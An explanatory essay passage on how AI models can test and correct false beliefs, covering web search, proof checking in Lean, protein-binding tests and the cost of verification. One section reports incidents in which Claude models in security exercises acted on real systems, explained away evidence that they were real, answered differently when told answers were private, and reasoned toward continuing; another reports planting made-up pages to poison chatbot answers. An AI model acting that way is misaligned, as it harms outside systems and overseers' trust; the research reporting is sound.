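In the case of the fish in the wrong lake, a model with search can find the second paper itself, so the user no longer has to know about it and put it in the prompt. But the model has to decide to search. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about invented papers and artworks and about real but little-known ones. Models guessed more often and abstained less often on the real items, which Fan and colleagues tentatively attribute to the traces that real items leave in the training text.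 If a model decides when to search the same way it decides when to abstain, it may skip the search on the thinly documented subjects it has half-learned.

The benefit of searching also depends on what the search returns. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search helped five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models find and correct false statements. The weaker models gained most, but even with search they could do worse than the best models without it. Some of the search results were incomplete or irrelevant, and the weaker models had trouble using them.

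The results are least reliable where the web has almost nothing on a subject. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, chose 56 topics with little or no trustworthy coverage and published one made-up page about each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The made-up pages turned up in 31% of the answers overall, and in 42.3% when the page's website was at least moderately visible to search engines. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a page included a warning about it. Sceptically worded questions made little difference.

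An answer can cite a page without endorsing it, so the 31% figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots were fooled. But most readers got no hint that the answer relied on a single unknown source. Guerra and colleagues observe that someone looking at ordinary search results can see that the sources are few and odd, while a chatbot's summary hides this.

A search can only find measurements someone has already made. If the only paper on the fish names the wrong lake, a model that searches will find that paper and give the wrong answer with a real citation.

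### Checking a proof

Some questions can be answered without observation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain strip of the complex plane lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

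The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so nobody could read it all. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every deduction follows from the axioms and results already proved. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement in which the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

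The length shows why each step needs a check. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes each line correctly with a probability of 0.999999, and that one bad line ruins the argument. The chance that all 17 million lines are right is then

0.999999<sup>17,000,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−17</sup> ≈ 0.00000004.

Even a writer that accurate would almost certainly fail without correction. The kernel tests every line equally well regardless of how often the subject appears in the training text, even when nobody has stated the theorem before.

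A bug in the kernel could still let an error through, so the verifiers ran several checkers. According to Mint, two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Fifteen language models voting on a question offer much less protection because they share many of their errors.

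A checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so it would pass a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers confirmed that the statement matches the original hypothesis and that the proof adds no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments, so the evidence that they are correct comes from the checking rather than from anyone understanding the whole proof.

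This strongly supports Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to systematic facts. When claims follow from axioms, a learner can test them as densely as computer time allows. It can't test claims about where a fish lives this way, because they don't follow from any axioms.

### Testing proteins

Laboratory experiments can settle questions that neither a search nor a proof can, and a model can help by proposing what to test. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described an example. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, some linked to cancer or immune diseases, and marked a site on each. The model wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins that might attach there. Specialised biology models then turned the shapes into amino acid sequences and helped choose candidates.

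OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of these candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the number for each target, from 18 for the immune protein IL-17A to one for TrkA. The rate depends on how strictly the developers filter designs before the test and on what they count as binding, so it doesn't measure the model alone.

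Each candidate is in effect a claim that a particular protein will bind a particular target, and 287 of the 322 claims were wrong. That error rate would be terrible for a chatbot that answers medical questions, but it did little harm here because laboratory tests identified the 35 good designs before anyone relied on them.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists wonder whether the models have learned how proteins work or partly reproduce their training data. According to Infobae, OpenAI replied that the model proposed two sequences for one new shape, that the sequences differed at 44 positions, and that both showed signs of binding. Doubt about how the model arrived at its designs doesn't affect the 35 results, because a binding test measures the protein regardless of how it was designed.

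### How many false claims a discovery costs

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, by Arda Uzunoglu and colleagues, builds on the fact that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that the training text doesn't contain. The original bound on hallucination leaves almost no room for discoveries, because it treats all unseen statements as about equally likely to be true. In science, though, what is known makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. The paper's "frontier" is the set of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle.

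Suppose a model makes 100 claims from the frontier, each with a probability *g* of being true. On average 100*g* will be discoveries and 100(1 − *g*) will be false, so the number of discoveries per false claim is

*g*/(1 − *g*).

At *g* = 0.5 the model makes one discovery for every false claim. At *g* = 0.1 it makes nine false claims for every discovery, a ratio of 0.1/0.9. If the claims differ in plausibility, *g* is their average plausibility, weighted by how often the model makes each one.

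A model can get more hits per miss by staying closer to what is known, but its discoveries then become less surprising. OpenAI's experiments fit this pattern. Of the 322 new designs, 35 were hits and 287 were misses, or about 0.12 hits per miss. When the model only had to redesign the binding loops of existing antibodies, 128 of 182 versions still bound, or about 2.4 hits per miss. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so distance from known proteins may not be the whole reason for the gap.

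The formula describes the model's claims before anyone tests them. If a reliable test takes effort *c*, a discovery takes *c*/*g* on average, which is ten tests at *g* = 0.1. The quality of the test also matters more when *g* is low. If a test accepts every true claim and 5% of the false ones, then out of 100 claims at *g* = 0.5 it accepts 50 true ones and 2.5 false ones, so about 5% of the accepted claims are false. At *g* = 0.1, it accepts 10 true ones and 4.5 false ones, so 31% are false. A proof checker hardly ever accepts a false claim, so it is useful even when nearly all attempts fail. Web search is much worse at filtering out false claims on subjects where the answer can depend on a single page.

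Some of a model's new claims will also fall outside the frontier, where almost no claims are true. If half do and *g* is 0.1 for the rest, only 5% of all its new claims are true.

### Materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive bounds in which the scope for discovery grows with the share of singletons in the training data, as the minimum rate of hallucination does. This is because many singletons mean that much is missing from the data.

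The researchers tested this on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a crystal structure without its composition, and had to name the exact formula. The model learned from a November 2024 copy of a public materials database, and the test used only formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A singleton was a combination of elements that occurred once in the training examples. The researchers varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100% and kept the number of examples fixed.

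With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula 21.3% of the time when there were no singletons and 27.8% of the time when every example was a singleton. In the genomics task, the models had to propose one change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given activity in three cell types. Discoveries also rose with the share of singletons in this task.

As the share of singletons grew, gpt-oss-20b produced more formulas it had never seen, including more right ones and more wrong ones. The theory predicts this increase in hallucinations. The researchers measured both kinds on materials from the same 2024 copy that were missing from the training examples.

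Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 and changed only how many of them appeared once, because a set with more singletons usually covers more combinations of elements, which might have explained the gain. Discoveries still increased with the number of singletons. Letting the model reason for longer raised the success rate at every level, but the trend remained. It disappeared when the model went through the same examples three or five times. This repetition had made the model less well calibrated, especially on the sets with many singletons.

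The gain of 6.5 percentage points is modest, and "discovery" here means matching a formula that scientists had already recorded. A different material with the right properties would not count. Allowing 16 attempts also makes the result look better than it is, because the researchers could pick out the correct one with an answer key, while a chemist without the key would have to test the candidates.

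### Waiting for an answer

The answer key for the materials task existed only because ten months had passed and other people had made the missing measurements. Similarly, the Metaculus forecasting questions on which three language models shared many errors could be used as a test only once their outcomes were known.

A more capable system can't do much to speed up a long drug trial. It can give a drug to many patients at once, but it can't observe ten years of side effects in less than ten years. If it revises its beliefs after each such trial, it gets four corrections in four decades, while it might run billions of proof checks over the same period. Animal studies and simulations can give earlier hints, but the conclusion then depends on how well they predict the real outcome in patients, and testing that requires waiting for the long-term results.

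### Evidence that a model explains away

Even an easy check can't correct a false belief if the model doesn't run it or doesn't accept the result. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted on real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Their initial belief that everything around them was simulated was therefore reasonable, though the evidence against it soon became strong.

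Claude Mythos 5 mostly read that evidence as a sign of how good the simulation was. After it came across several real internet domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When outside systems reacted to its actions, it took the reactions for scripted parts of the exercise. It never systematically tested whether the environment was real.

Anthropic later showed separate copies of the same model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated only about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%. The copies were asked directly, but that can't explain the 72%, because the model did address the question in those cases. The model was able to interpret the evidence correctly but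 didn't do so in the context of the incident.

A little probability theory shows how a belief can survive so much measurement. Suppose the model starts with a 5% probability that the systems are real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If each new observation is twice as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one, and the observations are independent, then after five of them the odds are

(1/19) · 2<sup>5</sup> = 32/19,

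and the probability has risen to about 63%. But if the model assumes that an elaborate simulation would produce exactly the same observations, each one multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 5% however many there are. At one point Anthropic did ask for a probability, and Mythos 5 said 5%. Asked why it was going ahead if there was any such chance, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

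The belief also grew stronger over time. Anthropic stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged this possibility. That share later fell almost to zero, then partly recovered after the software condensed the model's long context for the second time. The model's own earlier reasoning seems to have influenced it more than the new evidence did. Fan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in ordinary conversations, where 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

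Running a test was not enough either. In another of the incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real. Most of what it found indicated that it was, but the model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, and only eventually realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, largely because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It rarely questioned this assumption.

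Mythos 5 may not have held a false belief in the full sense. It asserted the claim, used it in its reasoning and defended it under questioning, but its answers were not stable. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. In July Anthropic wrote that the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. It now considers that statement too strong, because the statement relied on what the models said they believed, and thinks their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Whether the cause was false belief or biased reasoning makes little difference to correction. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more willing to say so but did not clearly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that they were real made it mostly stop.

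Training appears to help. In a separate test, Anthropic found the lowest rates of biased reasoning in two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Questions that nobody will pay to check

Many false beliefs will last simply because checking them isn't worth the money. If a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong and the error would cost *H*, a check that reliably finds the error is worthwhile only if

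*p* · *H* > *c*,

where *c* is again the cost of the check. Suppose a trip to the lake costs $5,000 and there is a 20% chance that the paper named the wrong lake. The trip pays for itself only if the mistake would cost more than $25,000. It might, if a government is about to build a dam there, but for a student's essay it won't. Cheaper robots and sensors would bring more lakes within reach. There would still be far more obscure claims than anyone has a reason to test, and a system that spends its resources sensibly would leave most of them alone.

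Some measurements can no longer be made, however much money is available. If a fish species is extinct and its lake has dried up, no one can catch the fish to learn its habitat, though preserved specimens might give a clue. If a fire destroyed the only record of a person's birthday and everyone who knew it has died, no experiment can recover the date. A model can still avoid a confident error by saying that the habitat comes from a single paper or that no record of the birthday survives.
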